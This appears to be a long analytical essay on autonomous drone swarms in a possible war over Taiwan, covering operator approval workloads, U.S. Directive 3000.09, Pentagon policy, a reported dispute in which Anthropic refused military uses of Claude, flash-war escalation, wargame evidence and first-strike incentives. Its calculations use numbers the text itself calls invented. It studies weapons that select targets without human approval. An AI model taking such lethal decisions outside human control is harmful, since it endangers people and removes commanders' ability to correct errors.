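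That is far fewer than the about 500 pilots needed to fly 500 drones of the kind most common in Ukraine. But if there is only one minute to approve the attacks, each person can make only three decisions, and the force needs 167 people. If there are less than 20 seconds, no number of people is enough, because each decision takes 20 seconds.

These figures are minimums because they assume that requests arrive evenly, nobody pauses between decisions, and no drone sends a second request. If half the drones lose their first target and send another request, the work requires 25 people instead of 17. If all 500 requests arrive at once, 17 people need ten minutes to answer them, and in that time a landing craft can cover the last 5 km to the beach.

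Coordination between the drones can reduce the number of approvals needed. If the 500 drones are attacking 100 ships, an operator could approve each ship once and let the software send five drones to it. Four people could then make all the decisions in ten minutes, and 34 could make them in one. A shortage of people is therefore a weak reason to give up approval in attacks on ships, but a stronger one when drones attack individual soldiers and vehicles, because there are many more targets. Adding people doesn't solve the problem of jamming, because each of them needs a working link.

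### Reaction speed

Speed matters most in defence. In the earlier laser example, the defenders had 100 seconds before the drones arrived. An operator who needs 20 seconds per drone can approve five shots in that time, so approving one shot at each of 120 drones would take 24 operators. Militaries accepted automatic defences long ago. Missile interception systems that meet the Pentagon's definition of autonomous weapons have existed for decades, as Lundgren and Wood point out.

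An invasion fleet moves much more slowly. At an assumed 28 km/h, a ship would take almost an hour and a half to cross the outer layer, which gives an operator plenty of time to check an image. The time pressure arises because the drones are exposed to fire while they wait for approval. A laser that needs five seconds per drone could destroy four while an operator decides on one attack. The operator could avoid these losses by deciding before the drones come within range, provided that their cameras can identify the ship from that distance. The need for speed is therefore a good argument for automatic defence, but a weaker one for automatic attacks on ships.

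### The fear that the opponent has delegated

In 2016 Robert Work, then the deputy defence secretary and a leading advocate of the third offset, warned that the United States might face a competitor more willing than it was to delegate authority to machines, and would then have to decide how to compete.

Some invented numbers show how this fear can change a decision. Suppose a government values an even fight at 50, a fight in which only its own weapons attack without approval at 60, and one in which only the enemy's do at 30, because it dreads a likely defeat more than it enjoys a likely victory. Delegating attack decisions to the weapons also leads to mistakes, which lower the value of any outcome by 15 for the side that delegates. If the enemy has kept human approval, the government does better to keep it too (50 against 45), but if the enemy has delegated, it does better to delegate (35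 against 30). It should therefore delegate once it thinks the enemy is more likely than not to have done so. If both sides reason this way and delegate, each ends up with 35, when both would have had 50 by keeping human approval.

Neither government can inspect the other's software, so each one's estimate of that chance may be little more than suspicion. President Trump said in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) that competitors use autonomous technologies "with little regard for appropriate human oversight", but the memorandum gives no examples.

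Work's argument has since entered military doctrine. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, describes targeting guidance that the Pentagon approved in April 2026 without announcing it. According to the guidance, the speed of war and adversaries' progress in AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions, and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets on its own. The two statements are compatible because the guidance is about the future and the official was describing current practice.

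### What could replace per-target approval

A military that stops approving each target still has other forms of control, and would probably combine several.

| Arrangement | What a person decides | What happens when communications fail |
|---|---|---|
| Approved target class | What kind of object the drones may attack | The software keeps applying its description, and nobody can correct a wrong match |
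| Bounded area and time | Where the drones may attack, and until when | The limits still work if the drone's clock and navigation do, but the commander cannot adjust them |
| Recall | Whether to call the drones back | Recall is impossible, unless the drones stop by themselves when they lose contact |
| Supervision with a veto | Whether to stop a particular attack | The attack goes ahead |

Limits on area and time withstand jamming best, but the commander's knowledge of the area goes out of date. Suppose she studies an aerial picture of a stretch of sea 20 km wide and approves attacks there for two hours. A ship moving at 28 km/h can cross the whole area in 43 minutes. By the end of the two hours, the drones could meet a ship that was more than 50 km away when she looked. A half-hour limit would be safer, but the drones might find nothing before it ran out. An enemy who fakes satellite navigation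 signals could also shift the area in which the drones attack without them detecting it.

For a drone that can be recalled after launch, designers must decide what it does if it loses contact. If it continues the attack, the commander can no longer stop it, but if it turns back, an enemy can defeat it by jamming the signal. One compromise is to have the drone listen for a repeated signal to continue and abandon the attack after, say, ten minutes without one. This allows for brief interruptions, but an enemy can still stop the attack by jamming for longer than that.

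Under the April guidance, the Pentagon foresees moving from systems in which a human initiates actions to ones in which AI initiates them "with human monitoring". Giving supervisors a veto instead of requiring their approval saves labour only to the extent that some attacks go unexamined, because checking an attack takes as long in either case. In the example of 500 drones and ten minutes, one supervisor has time to examine 30 attacks, so examining them all would again take 17 people.

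Suppose five of the 500 drones have picked the wrong target. A lone supervisor who checks 30 attacks at random has only about a one-in-four chance of seeing at least one of the five. The software could flag doubtful cases, but this helps only if it can detect when its choice of target is unreliable. If each drone gives ten seconds' warning and the supervisor needs 20 seconds to examine an attack, she can't examine any of them in time to use her veto. She could still usefully stop the whole swarm if something was obviously wrong, but this would also stop the attacks on correct targets.

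### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The U.S. Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), does not define its standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment". As Just Security explains, the standard does not require operators to control a weapon constantly. It also does not require them to approve each target. A commander can exercise the judgment beforehand, when deciding which weapon to launch, what to launch it against, and what limits to set.

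Other obligations are more definite. People who authorise or operate the weapon must follow the law of war and the rules of engagement. The Pentagon must test whether the weapon works against an enemy who is trying to defeat it. The weapon must complete its attacks within a time and area that match the commander's intentions, and if it can't, it must stop or ask an operator before continuing. A drone that has lost its link can't ask, so it must stop.

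Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development, and again before fielding. A substantial change to the algorithms, the targets or the enemy's expected countermeasures can require a new review. In Ukraine each side often adapts to the other in less than 12 weeks, so a change could stop being useful before a careful review is finished.

Some weapons don't need the review. Supervised weapons that defend bases and crewed ships against saturation attacks are exempt, as long as they attack objects and not people. The deputy defence secretary can also waive the review for any weapon in cases of urgent military need, which would surely include an invasion of Taiwan. Human Rights Watch (2023) urges the Pentagon to limit these waivers and adds that the directive does not apply to the CIA.

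Semi-autonomous weapons are also exempt, and the exemption could be very wide in a war over Taiwan. The directive lets an operator of a semi-autonomous weapon select a specific target group, such as "a particular flotilla of enemy vessels", but not a general class, such as one model of tank. If a commander selected an invasion fleet of 300 ships as one flotilla, the drones might need no senior review, although software would choose which ships to hit. If the commander instead approved attacks on any landing ship in the same water, the drones would be autonomous weapons and would need review, even though they might sink the same ships.

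NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quotes a Pentagon official as saying that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop". This is misleading, because the directive also allows autonomous weapons to be approved.

### The revision due in 2026

The update to the directive that Trump ordered in June 2026 was due by early September, with yearly reviews after that. On 3 November, a draft article by Lundgren and Wood still quoted the 2023 definition as the American one. This suggests that the Pentagon had not publicly replaced the definition, but it is weak evidence about the rest of the directive.

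In a letter to Hegseth, the Democratic senator Ruben Gallego asked how the Pentagon would reduce the risks if a revision sped up fielding, shortened testing or curtailed human judgment (Gallego 2026). Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 version, told NOTUS that he was less worried because he trusts the military to want reliable weapons. That expectation is reasonable in peacetime, but a military that was losing a war might accept a less reliable weapon, and that might be the right decision.

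The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the yearly defence policy bill would put more of this into law by requiring that operators can supervise a weapon, intervene and take manual control, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). These terms are clearer than "appropriate levels", but operators can do these things only with a working link to the weapon. A strict reading could rule out drones designed to keep attacking under jamming, while a loose one would require only that the controls work whenever the radio does. The looser reading seems more likely, since the committee also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. The bill would also make the Pentagon's operational testing office responsible for checking that the weapons work, although the Pentagon has proposed in the same year to cut that office's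 budget by two thirds.

### The dispute with Anthropic

Some of the pressure to keep humans involved has come from Anthropic, an AI company. In February 2026 it was in a dispute with the Pentagon over the use of its AI model Claude in fully autonomous weapons. The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting ‘most advanced AI’ into military hands* reports that the government blacklisted Anthropic as a supply chain risk after it refused to allow Claude to be used for such weapons or for mass surveillance.

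Trump's June memorandum responded to the wider problem of suppliers that set their own conditions. It tells agencies to ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can disable a military AI system, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. It also tells them to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy, though agencies may grant waivers of up to a year. The rule has a reasonable military basis, because a commander cannot rely on a weapon that its manufacturer might switch off during a battle. But it also means that a company's objections have little effect once it has delivered the software.

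The dispute probably matters less for drone swarms than for the planning that comes before an attack. A cheap drone under jamming can't connect to a large model in a distant data centre, so it needs smaller software on board. Claude's reported role in the war with Iran was in planning. NOTUS cites reports that it helped orchestrate 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours. That is an average of one every 86 seconds, but many people would have shared the work, so the figure alone does not show that anyone was rushed. It does show that software can influence an attack a good deal even when a human gives the order.

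### Whether the technology is ready

The Belfer Center estimated that fully autonomous weapons for defending Taiwan were at least five years away, which would mean the end of 2029 or later. One reason was that developers have little real data on how Chinese forces would behave in a large war, so they would have to train the software partly on synthetic data. Another was that advanced models use a lot of energy, which a drone has to carry. The software would also have to apply the law of war and the rules of engagement by itself, although the models are too complex for their choices to be explained to a human.

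Software that selects targets has already reached the battlefield. Just Security reports that in February 2025 Russia deployed the V2U, an attack drone that can reportedly find, select and hit targets without an operator. In July 2026 a Russian drone killed three civilians at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia. A New York Times investigation, cited in Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?*, found that operators had sent the drone towards the station and that its software had then chosen what to hit, probably some propane tanks. Investigators found a small commercial Nvidia computer in the wreckage.

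However, picking out a tank at a petrol station is much easier than finding a landing ship 60 km out at sea among decoys, escorts and perhaps civilian vessels. People also guided the Zaporizhzhia drone to the right place. The Belfer estimate concerned weapons with enough range and autonomy to carry out the whole attack, so neither Russian case refutes it.

American plans are now more ambitious. In October 2026 the acting Army secretary ordered faster work on "autonomous fires", according to the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. The order calls for fielding by fiscal year 2028, which ends in September 2028, more than a year before the Belfer Center's earliest date. But the order only sets a goal, and "autonomous fires" could include launchers that drive themselves while people choose the targets. As of July, Just Security knew of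 no report that the United States had deployed an offensive fully autonomous weapon, though the Pentagon had not directly denied doing so.

An estimate of five years now looks too long for drones that select a target within a small area, but it is still plausible for the long-range weapons that defending Taiwan would require. The timing depends heavily on how reliable the weapons have to be. A government that expects to lose without them may accept drones that choose the right target eight times in ten, long before a cautious testing office would approve them.

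### Whether bounded delegation is human control

Supporters of bounded delegation can point out that commanders have never chosen every victim. An officer who orders an artillery barrage on a wood does not decide which soldier each shell will kill, but is still considered in control of the attack. A commander who sets the type of target, the area and the time for a drone attack has arguably decided at least as much. The Pentagon official who spoke to NOTUS likewise said that responsibility for the lawful use of AI rests with the operator and the chain of command.

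Responsibility does not require control. A dog's owner may be responsible for a bite without having decided that the dog should bite. The *Human Authority Over Autonomous Weapons Act*, a 2026 bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would require "appropriate levels of human command responsibility", but a commander could in principle accept full responsibility for attacks she could not foresee.

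Opponents think a person should make the decision to kill. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand told NOTUS that lethal decisions "require a conscience, not just an algorithm". dpa-AFX's *AI On Track To 'crowd Out' Human Decision-making In Warfare* reports that Robin Geiss, who directs the UN's disarmament research institute, warned in October that AI was "on track to crowding out human decision-making". The comparison with artillery also has a weakness, because a shell falls roughly where the gunner aimed it, whoever is there, while a drone's target depends on how its software interprets sensor data. A commander may therefore know the exact boundaries of the attack area without knowing what the drones will attack inside it.

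Per-target approval does not guarantee informed decisions either, because the operator may be relying on a wrong label. Early in the war with Iran, American forces mistakenly hit a girls' school that they had labelled a military facility, reportedly because their data was out of date.

The most useful test of control is probably how well the commander can predict what the drones will attack. If a recent picture shows 40 landing ships and nothing else, and she approves attacks on large ships in that area for the next half hour, she knows almost exactly what she has ordered and has meaningful control. If she gives the same order during a blockade, with merchant ships passing through and a picture that is two hours old, she leaves the important decision of which ships to attack to the software.

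Even in the first case, one of the 40 ships may stop its engines and try to surrender after the drones have lost contact. An operator looking at that ship could spare it, but the commander approved the area half an hour earlier and can no longer change the order.

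## How swarms could start or widen a fight by mistake

Governments can usually contain a mistaken attack on one ship by apologising, paying compensation and grounding the drones until engineers find the fault. They are much less likely to contain it if the other side's weapons respond before anyone learns of the mistake. This is a form of inadvertent escalation, a widening of conflict that nobody intended. Altmann and Sauer based much of their 2017 case against autonomous weapons on this danger.

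### Two swarms and a false alarm

One argument starts with a severe political crisis in which both sides believe war could break out. Each side has a swarm close to the other's. An attack from that distance would arrive almost at once, so each swarm's software has to react without waiting for a person.

A swarm's software could mistake a glint of sunlight for a rocket's flame, or mistake a malfunction or a sudden move by an opposing swarm for an attack. It could then make the drones evade or shoot. Evading is less likely to start a fight, but a swarm that holds fire may lose its drones before it can use them, so its designers have a reason to let it shoot.

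If one swarm fires on another because of a false alarm, the second swarm's software shoots back. The first swarm then detects real shots, which seem to confirm the false alarm. By the time an officer on either side has looked at a screen, both sides may have lost dozens of drones, and perhaps a ship and its crew.

The false alarm was the only error. After that, both swarms acted as their designers intended, so more accurate sensors on the second swarm would not have helped.

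Altmann and Sauer add that militaries could not test such an encounter beforehand. American engineers can fly two American swarms against each other, but they don't have access to China's. Altmann and Sauer conclude that fully autonomous swarms would interact unpredictably and could turn a crisis into a war, or a limited war into a larger one. They accept that the argument does not apply when only one side has such weapons, but both sides would probably have them in a war over Taiwan.

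How quickly the exchange grows depends on how strongly each swarm responds. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one drone attacks by mistake and each side launches two drones for every one that attacks it. Successive launches are 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, so after nine replies the two sides have launched over 1,000 drones. If the swarms are 100 metres apart and the drones fly at 50 metres per second, each reply takes two seconds to arrive and all nine take 18 seconds, less than the 20 seconds the operator in the earlier examples needed to decide on a single attack.

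If the swarms are 5 km apart, the same nine replies take 15 minutes, and a supervisor with a working link has time to stop them. The argument is therefore much stronger for swarms that shadow each other closely than for swarms on opposite sides of the Taiwan Strait. (Missiles and lasers would shorten the time.)

The exchange can also die out. If one side launches two drones for each attacker but the other launches only four for every ten, each full cycle is a fifth smaller than the last, because 2 × 0.4 = 0.8. One government could therefore prevent a runaway exchange without the enemy's agreement by programming its own swarm to launch fewer drones in response, but it would lose more drones if the attack turned out to be real.

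### Stock markets, a textbook and the Cold War

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) describes a "flash war" as a spiral of attacks and counter-attacks too fast for humans to interrupt. The phrase comes from the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when trading programs reacted to each other's sales faster than people could follow. The Dow Jones share index lost nearly 9% of its value within minutes and recovered in less than an hour. *AI Challenges for Society and Ethics* (2022) describes it as a trillion-dollar crash that lasted about 36 minutes. Scharre warned in Foreign Policy's *A Million Mistakes a Second* (2018) that the military equivalent would be disastrous.

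Altmann and Sauer's other commercial example is an out-of-print biology textbook whose price on Amazon reached $23.7 million in April 2011, because two sellers' programs were setting their prices based on each other's. In a hypothetical version, one program always sets its price 1% below its competitor's, to be the cheapest, while the other always sets its price 30% above, because its owner plans to buy the book from the first seller and resell it. Each rule makes sense alone, but together they raise the price by 28.7% per round, so a $50 book passes $23.7 million after 52 rounds.

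The textbook pricing example is good evidence that two programs can each follow their owner's instructions and produce a result neither owner wants. But it is weak evidence of how often swarms would do this, because sellers risk almost nothing by using foolish pricing rules, while militaries have more reason to be careful.

Markets also have an authority that can stop trading, but no authority can stop a battle between the American and Chinese navies. In 2010 automatic "circuit breakers" suspended high-speed trading, and regulators have since improved them, although Altmann and Sauer say that small crashes still occur daily. The financial damage was also easier to undo than the loss of a ship's crew would be, because share prices recovered.

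Markets are more dangerous than swarms in another respect, because a program can raise a price forever at no cost, while a swarm runs out of drones. In the example of the two swarms, the shooting might stop after 18 seconds because neither side had anything left to launch. Software could fight such a battle before leaders heard of it, but a war would follow only if they decided to send more forces, so "flash battle" would be a better name than "flash war."

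Altmann and Sauer's third comparison is with the false nuclear alarms of the Cold War. Sunlight reflected off clouds caused one, and training tapes loaded into the warning system by accident caused another. People checked the warnings and found them false. They had 10 to 30 minutes to do so if the supposed attack was by ballistic missile, and hours if it was by bomber. After the Cuban Missile Crisis, they also had a hotline between Moscow and Washington. In 1983 Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer whose screen showed incoming American missiles, correctly reported a malfunction instead of an attack.

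Swarms at close range would leave no time for such checks. But if Petrov's superiors had believed the warning, the first shot might have been nuclear. After a fight between drones, leaders could still investigate before ordering anything worse.

People don't always catch a machine's errors. In 2003, American Patriot missile crews fired on friendly aircraft because they trusted the system's false identification. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* cites this as an example of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too much. A human operator helps only if she has time to check the system's output and some reason to doubt it.

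### How often a rare error would occur

Even if errors are very rare for each swarm, one can still be likely somewhere in a large force. Suppose a pair of opposing swarms produces one false alarm per 10,000 hours of contact, which is more than a year of continuous contact. Over a three-day crisis, any one pair would have only about a 0.7% chance of a false alarm.

Now put 100 such pairs around Taiwan for the same 72 hours. Together they spend 7,200 hours in contact, so the expected number of false alarms is 0.72. If the alarms are independent of one another, the chance of at least one is

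1 − e^(−0.72) ≈ 0.51

or about 51%. With ten pairs it would be about 7%. If the 100 pairs stayed for a month, a false alarm would be almost certain.

A false alarm would not always lead to war. If the software fired on one false alarm in ten, the other side fired back automatically in half of those cases, and leaders then escalated one out of five of those exchanges, the chance of the three-day crisis becoming a war this way would be about 0.7%. Over ten such crises, the combined risk would be about 7%. If an operator had to confirm the first shot and rejected nine false alarms out of ten, the risk per crisis would fall to 0.07%.

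These probabilities are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. But the example suggests that governments can reduce the danger at several points. A rule against firing on a single sensor's warning might help as much as a far better sensor would.

Proving that a swarm is safe enough would be very hard. For the chance of any false alarm among the 100 pairs to be as low as 1%, each pair would have to average no more than one false alarm per 716,000 hours of contact. Testers would need about 2.1 million hours of contact without a false alarm to be 95% confident of that rate. Flying day and night, one pair would take about 245 years to log those hours, and 100 pairs would take about two and a half. Any important change to either swarm's software could make the earlier hours irrelevant.

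### When every drone has the same flaw

The calculation assumed that drones make errors independently, but drones with the same software don't, because whatever fools one may fool the rest.

If 1,000 attacks each have a 1% chance of error and the errors are independent, about ten will hit the wrong target. The number varies a little, but the chance of more than 20 errors is less than one in 500. A commander can plan for ten errors, and an enemy who suffers them may recognise them as ordinary mistakes of war.

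Suppose instead that the software works perfectly except in one unusual condition, such as low sun behind a ship with a certain kind of mast. This happens in one operation out of 100, and all 1,000 attacks in that operation go wrong. Both weapons average ten errors per operation, but this one's errors all occur in a single catastrophic operation out of every 100.

Testing would probably miss such a flaw. If the Pentagon ran 20 full trials under randomly varying conditions, there would be an 82% chance that the condition never came up and officials saw 20,000 correct attacks in a row. An enemy who discovered the flaw could also trigger it on purpose, for example by fitting the same mast to a hospital ship, and then blame the United States for the attack.

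An advantage of shared software is that engineers who find a flaw can correct it in every drone at once. A military could give different swarms different software so that one flaw could not affect them all, but this would cost more and make it harder for the swarms to work together.

Human operators' errors are more independent, because 34 people looking at 34 pictures will not all be fooled by the same sunlight. But they can still all rely on the same bad data, as the Americans who hit the Iranian girls' school apparently did.

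Flash wars and shared flaws can also combine. If the 100 pairs of swarms around Taiwan all ran the same software, the same weather might set off false alarms in many places within minutes. Because the alarms would come in clusters, the chance of having none would be higher than if the same average number occurred independently. But a cluster would look to the other side like a coordinated attack.

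### The RAND wargame

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by Yuna Huh Wong, John Yurchak and colleagues at RAND, describes a wargame that examined this kind of escalation. In the game's future scenario, China dominated the region, and the United States, Japan and South Korea were trying to balance against it. All four had AI and autonomous weapons. The researchers wanted to find out whether decisions at machine speed would lead to escalation at machine speed.

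RAND reports that the speed of the autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation in the game. In a 2020 RAND interview, *The Serious Side of Gaming*, Wong said the machines "escalated in ways that humans didn't expect and couldn't manage". The fighting spread until it killed people, and after the first deaths "it was a different game". Her team had wondered beforehand whether robots might simply destroy each other without anyone caring.

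The players also switched their systems to different autonomous settings during the conflict to show resolve. RAND concluded that crewed forces may deter better than uncrewed ones, though allies might not see a switch to uncrewed forces as a weaker commitment. It also expected machines to be worse than people at understanding the signals involved in deterrence, especially signals that the other side wants to de-escalate. For example, software that recognises ships by their shape may still classify an enemy ship as a target after it slows down and turns its guns away, a signal that a captain would probably understand.

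RAND called its study of a single game exploratory. The weapons were imaginary, so their behaviour in the game came from people's assumptions. At least under those assumptions, the game is good evidence that machine speed can surprise the people nominally in charge. It doesn't show how often this would happen, or whether the same players would have escalated anyway with ordinary ships and aircraft.

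### Experiments with comparison groups

Other experiments have allowed such comparisons by running several versions of the same crisis. In one, described in an article in War on the Rocks, every team lost an aircraft to enemy fire, but some teams learned that it had a crew and others that it was a drone. The teams that lost a drone escalated less.

This result fits Wong's account, since human deaths were the deciding factor in both cases. So a clash in which two swarms destroy only each other might be fairly easy to stop. The hellscape plan is more dangerous in this respect because its drones would attack ships with hundreds of people on board.

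Drones could still raise the overall risk if they made incidents more frequent. If they tripled the number of incidents and halved the chance that each would escalate, the total risk would rise by half. CNA's *Impact of Unmanned Systems to Escalation Dynamics*, a review of real operations, found that uncrewed systems can increase both deliberate and inadvertent escalation. It notes that these systems allow new kinds of missions for which no norms yet exist. Some incidents, such as collisions, would involve no shooting. After running a tabletop game with the Hoover Institution, CNAS urged Washington to take the lead on rules to prevent collisions between American and Chinese drones, according to Breaking Defense (2024).

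*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) describes the experiment closest to the Taiwan case. The experiment was designed mainly to compare people with language models, but the results for people are useful on their own. The researchers divided 214 people with military, government, intelligence or academic backgrounds into 48 teams. Each team advised the US president in a crisis where small Chinese militia vessels were near an American aircraft carrier group close to the Taiwan Strait.

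In the first move, teams recommended rules for using a new AI-enabled weapon. The researchers randomly varied the weapon's accuracy and its crew's training. In the second move's scenario, the president had used the weapon regardless of the team's advice, and it had misfired and caused casualties among the Chinese militia. The researchers then varied whether China wanted to escalate or keep the status quo.

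China's behaviour affected the teams' choices, but the weapon's accuracy and the crew's training had no detectable effect. This may mean that political intentions matter more to leaders than technical details, even after a fatal accident. However, with only 48 teams, a comparison of about 24 with 24 others could miss a moderate effect. The misfire was scripted, so the experiment doesn't measure how likely one is.

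CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* reached a similar result. In early 2023 its researchers ran randomised crisis games in which players were uncertain how far a rival great power had integrated AI. The level of AI had no observable effect on strategy, and players generally combined diplomacy, economic pressure and other tools. This is reasonable evidence that the existence of enemy AI does not in itself make people reckless, but much weaker evidence against a flash war, because people would not be making the decisions in the first exchanges.

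### An order or a fault

In Lamparth and colleagues' experiment, the teams advised the country whose weapon had misfired, and the researchers told them it had not performed as intended. China's leaders would have had no such assurance. To them, a faulty drone that hits a ship looks the same as one following orders.

The American government might not know at first either. If the drone had lost its radio link, its controllers would have no record of its last minutes, and a one-way attack drone destroys its memory when it explodes.

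Suppose a drone has killed nine Chinese sailors, and Chinese leaders think it equally likely that someone ordered the attack or that the drone had a fault. Washington apologises and blames a fault. If it would do so nine times in ten after a real fault and six times in ten after a limited attack that it wanted to deny, the apology raises the probability of a fault only from 50% to 60%.

An action that gives up a military advantage would be more persuasive. Suppose Washington would pull all its drones back by 100 km half the time after a fault, but only one time in 20 after an attack it had ordered. (These numbers are invented too.) If it does pull them back, the probability of a fault rises to about 91%. But a government may refuse to give up that advantage in the middle of a crisis.

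Errors from a flaw shared by many drones would be the hardest to explain as accidents. One stray drone is a believable accident, but if 300 drones attack at the same moment, Chinese leaders who think of faults as isolated events will conclude that someone gave an order, even though one bad line of software could have caused every attack.

Autonomy could also make false excuses more attractive. A government that wanted to test an opponent's reaction could order a small attack and blame the software. Once leaders know or suspect that this has happened, they will be less likely to believe another government when it truthfully blames a software error.

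Deliberate signals have a related problem. *When Speed Kills*, a 2019 article by Horowitz, examines how greater speed and less human control would affect deterrence. *How AI could make wars go nuclear*, a 2026 article by a journalist, describes one of his hypothetical examples, in which President Kennedy sets autonomous weapons during the Cuban Missile Crisis to fire on any Soviet ship that crosses the American blockade line. If Soviet leaders believed him, the threat could be more effective than an ordinary one, because he would have no chance to change his mind. Cold War strategists compared this kind of commitment to throwing the steering wheel out of the car window in a game of chicken.

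But a Soviet captain could not have seen the software setting, just as China could not check an automatic threat over Taiwan. The players in RAND's game who changed their settings to show resolve would have the same difficulty in a real war. If the threat did work as a commitment, it would also apply to a captain who crossed the line because his navigation had failed.

### Horowitz's reply

Horowitz takes these dangers seriously but doubts that militaries would risk them. In *When Speed Kills* he wrote that in a crisis few things matter more to militaries than "informational awareness and control over decisions". Commanders do not want a weapon that might start a war without their knowledge. Horowitz's 2026 article adds that "militaries want their systems to work" and that a weapon with serious safety flaws does not, by definition, work. The American military has already adopted AI more slowly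 because it is difficult to test. Horowitz also points out that tired, angry or badly trained people make fatal errors, some of which software might prevent.

Altmann and Sauer partly agree, saying that the risk of friendly fire at machine speed gives militaries a reason to keep humans involved. The disagreement is about whether that reason would outweigh the advantage of speed. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Crises*, a 2018 article in Strategic Studies Quarterly, observes that shrinking reaction times could make human supervisors a liability.

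Some evidence from wargames supports Horowitz. *How AI could make wars go nuclear* describes a Hoover Institution game in autumn 2025 in which the journalist who wrote it played a Chinese leader. The Chinese fleet had an AI system that could coordinate the defence of all its ships and had reached 95% accuracy in tests. Every group required a human to give the final order to fire, and kept that rule however dangerous the crisis became. The game's script had the system malfunction and kill Americans anyway. The players were political staff and China specialists, though, and were in no danger themselves if the human acted too slowly.

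If leaders hold back unreliable weapons, as Horowitz argues, teams with the inaccurate weapon should have recommended stricter rules than teams with the accurate one. Lamparth and colleagues found no such difference in their experiment. The teams may have been cautious about both weapons, which would be reassuring, but they may instead have paid too little attention to accuracy.

Horowitz's argument is also stronger for nuclear weapons, the main subject of the 2026 article, than for cheap drones. No government would accept a nuclear missile that chose the wrong target one time in 100, but many would accept a $35,000 drone with that error rate. Horowitz seems to see the difference. At a seminar that Sullivan summarised in *A Stable Nuclear Future?* for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a Washington nonprofit, he said conventional military uses of autonomy potentially posed a "large risk" to crisis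 stability.

In the 2026 article he expects the danger to change over time. People often trust a new technology too much, may trust it too little after some accidents, and become more realistic with experience. The danger would be greatest when militaries are enthusiastic enough to deploy the software but its reliability problems remain. CSET's *U.S. Military Investments in Autonomy and AI* likewise warns that over-eager adoption could cause inadvertent escalation by putting systems into use before they can understand context. The US Army's order to field "autonomous fires" by 2028 suggests that the most dangerous period could be close.

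More fundamentally, reliable weapons would not prevent everything Altmann and Sauer describe. In their example, the second swarm correctly detects an attack and correctly shoots back. A military could deploy a swarm that thorough testing showed almost never misidentifies an attack, and an exchange could still start because of the other side's false alarm. Horowitz's reply covers this case only if commanders worry about how their weapons will interact with the enemy's, as well as whether they work, and set them to hold back.

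### What evidence would decide

There is still too little evidence to settle the question, as Horowitz admits, but some of the missing evidence would be fairly easy to collect.

The most direct test of Altmann and Sauer's claim would be to have separate teams write the software for two opposing swarms, without seeing each other's work, and then run thousands of simulated encounters with occasional false alarms. If most exchanges ended after one or two shots under realistic rules of engagement, a flash war would look unlikely. If even 5% escalated out of control, a navy with 100 pairs of swarms in contact would have to take the risk very seriously. Flight tests with a few dozen drones could then show whether the simulation left out something important.

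Wargames could help researchers study the human decisions involved. In September 2026 War on the Rocks published a call for analytic games, which control the variables and repeat the same scenario often enough for statistical tests. One useful game would put players on the side that is attacked. For some teams the attack would result from a real fault, and for others from a deliberate order disguised as a fault. Both groups would receive the same apology, and the researchers would count how often each retaliated. In another game, players who required human approval would sometimes lose a ship because of the delay.

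The best evidence about Horowitz's reply would be how governments act in real wars. If a country that is losing still requires human approval to use weapons it doesn't fully trust, he is probably right that militaries are cautious. Russia's use of drones that reportedly choose their own targets is evidence against him. But Russia used them against an enemy it was already fighting, so a mistake could not start a war. A navy facing China in peacetime would have much more reason to be careful.

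The absence of accidents so far is weak evidence that swarms are safe, because militaries have hardly used real swarms in combat, let alone two opposing ones in a crisis. If swarms averaged one false alarm per 10,000 hours of contact, 1,000 hours would still pass without one about nine times out of ten.

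## Pressure to strike first, and the danger to nuclear forces

Even without a machine error, leaders may start a war they do not want because they fear the enemy is about to attack. Drone swarms could strengthen or weaken the pressure to strike first, depending on where each side keeps its drones and what those drones can reach.

### The condition for striking first

A general rule lies behind the earlier example of a leader who fears an attack. Let *P* be the value he places on peace, *F* the value of a war in which he strikes first, and *S* the value of a war in which the enemy does. Assume that he prefers peace to either war, and that *F* is better for him than *S*. If he waits, and the chance that the enemy will attack is *q*, his expected value is:

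(1 − q)P + qS

If he strikes first, he gets *F* whatever the enemy was planning. Striking first is therefore better for him when:

q > (P − F) ÷ (P − S)

The top of the fraction is what he loses by starting a war that might never have happened. The bottom is what he loses if he waits and the enemy attacks.

In two invented examples, P = 0. If F = −40 and S = −50, the threshold is 40 ÷ 50, or 80%. If F = −20 and S = −80, it is 20 ÷ 80, or 25%. If a report of enemy troop movements raised a leader's estimate of *q* from 10% to 30%, he would wait in the first example but attack in the second, even though he still thought peace more than twice as likely as an enemy attack.

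If one side learns that the other has become more worried about an attack, it has more reason to expect one and so more reason to strike first. Strategists call this the reciprocal fear of surprise attack. It is much more dangerous when each side would strike first at a 25% chance of being attacked than at an 80% chance, because a small scare can then lead either side to attack.

The formula leaves out other options a leader may have, such as moving his forces into hiding or telephoning the other capital. Nobody can measure *q* in a real crisis, either. But the formula is still useful for working out which features of a weapon would matter.

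### What swarms do to the threshold

Suppose both sides depend on drones, and each can keep its drones either exposed in a few warehouses or dispersed among many hidden sites. Exposed drones make an enemy first strike worse for their owner, which lowers his *S*. They also make a first strike more rewarding for the enemy, which raises the enemy's *F*. With the same invented values as before:

| Own drones | Enemy's drones | F | S | Threshold for striking first |
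|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dispersed | Dispersed | −40 | −50 | 80% |
| Exposed | Dispersed | −40 | −80 | 50% |
| Dispersed | Exposed | −20 | −50 | 40% |
| Exposed | Exposed | −20 | −80 | 25% |

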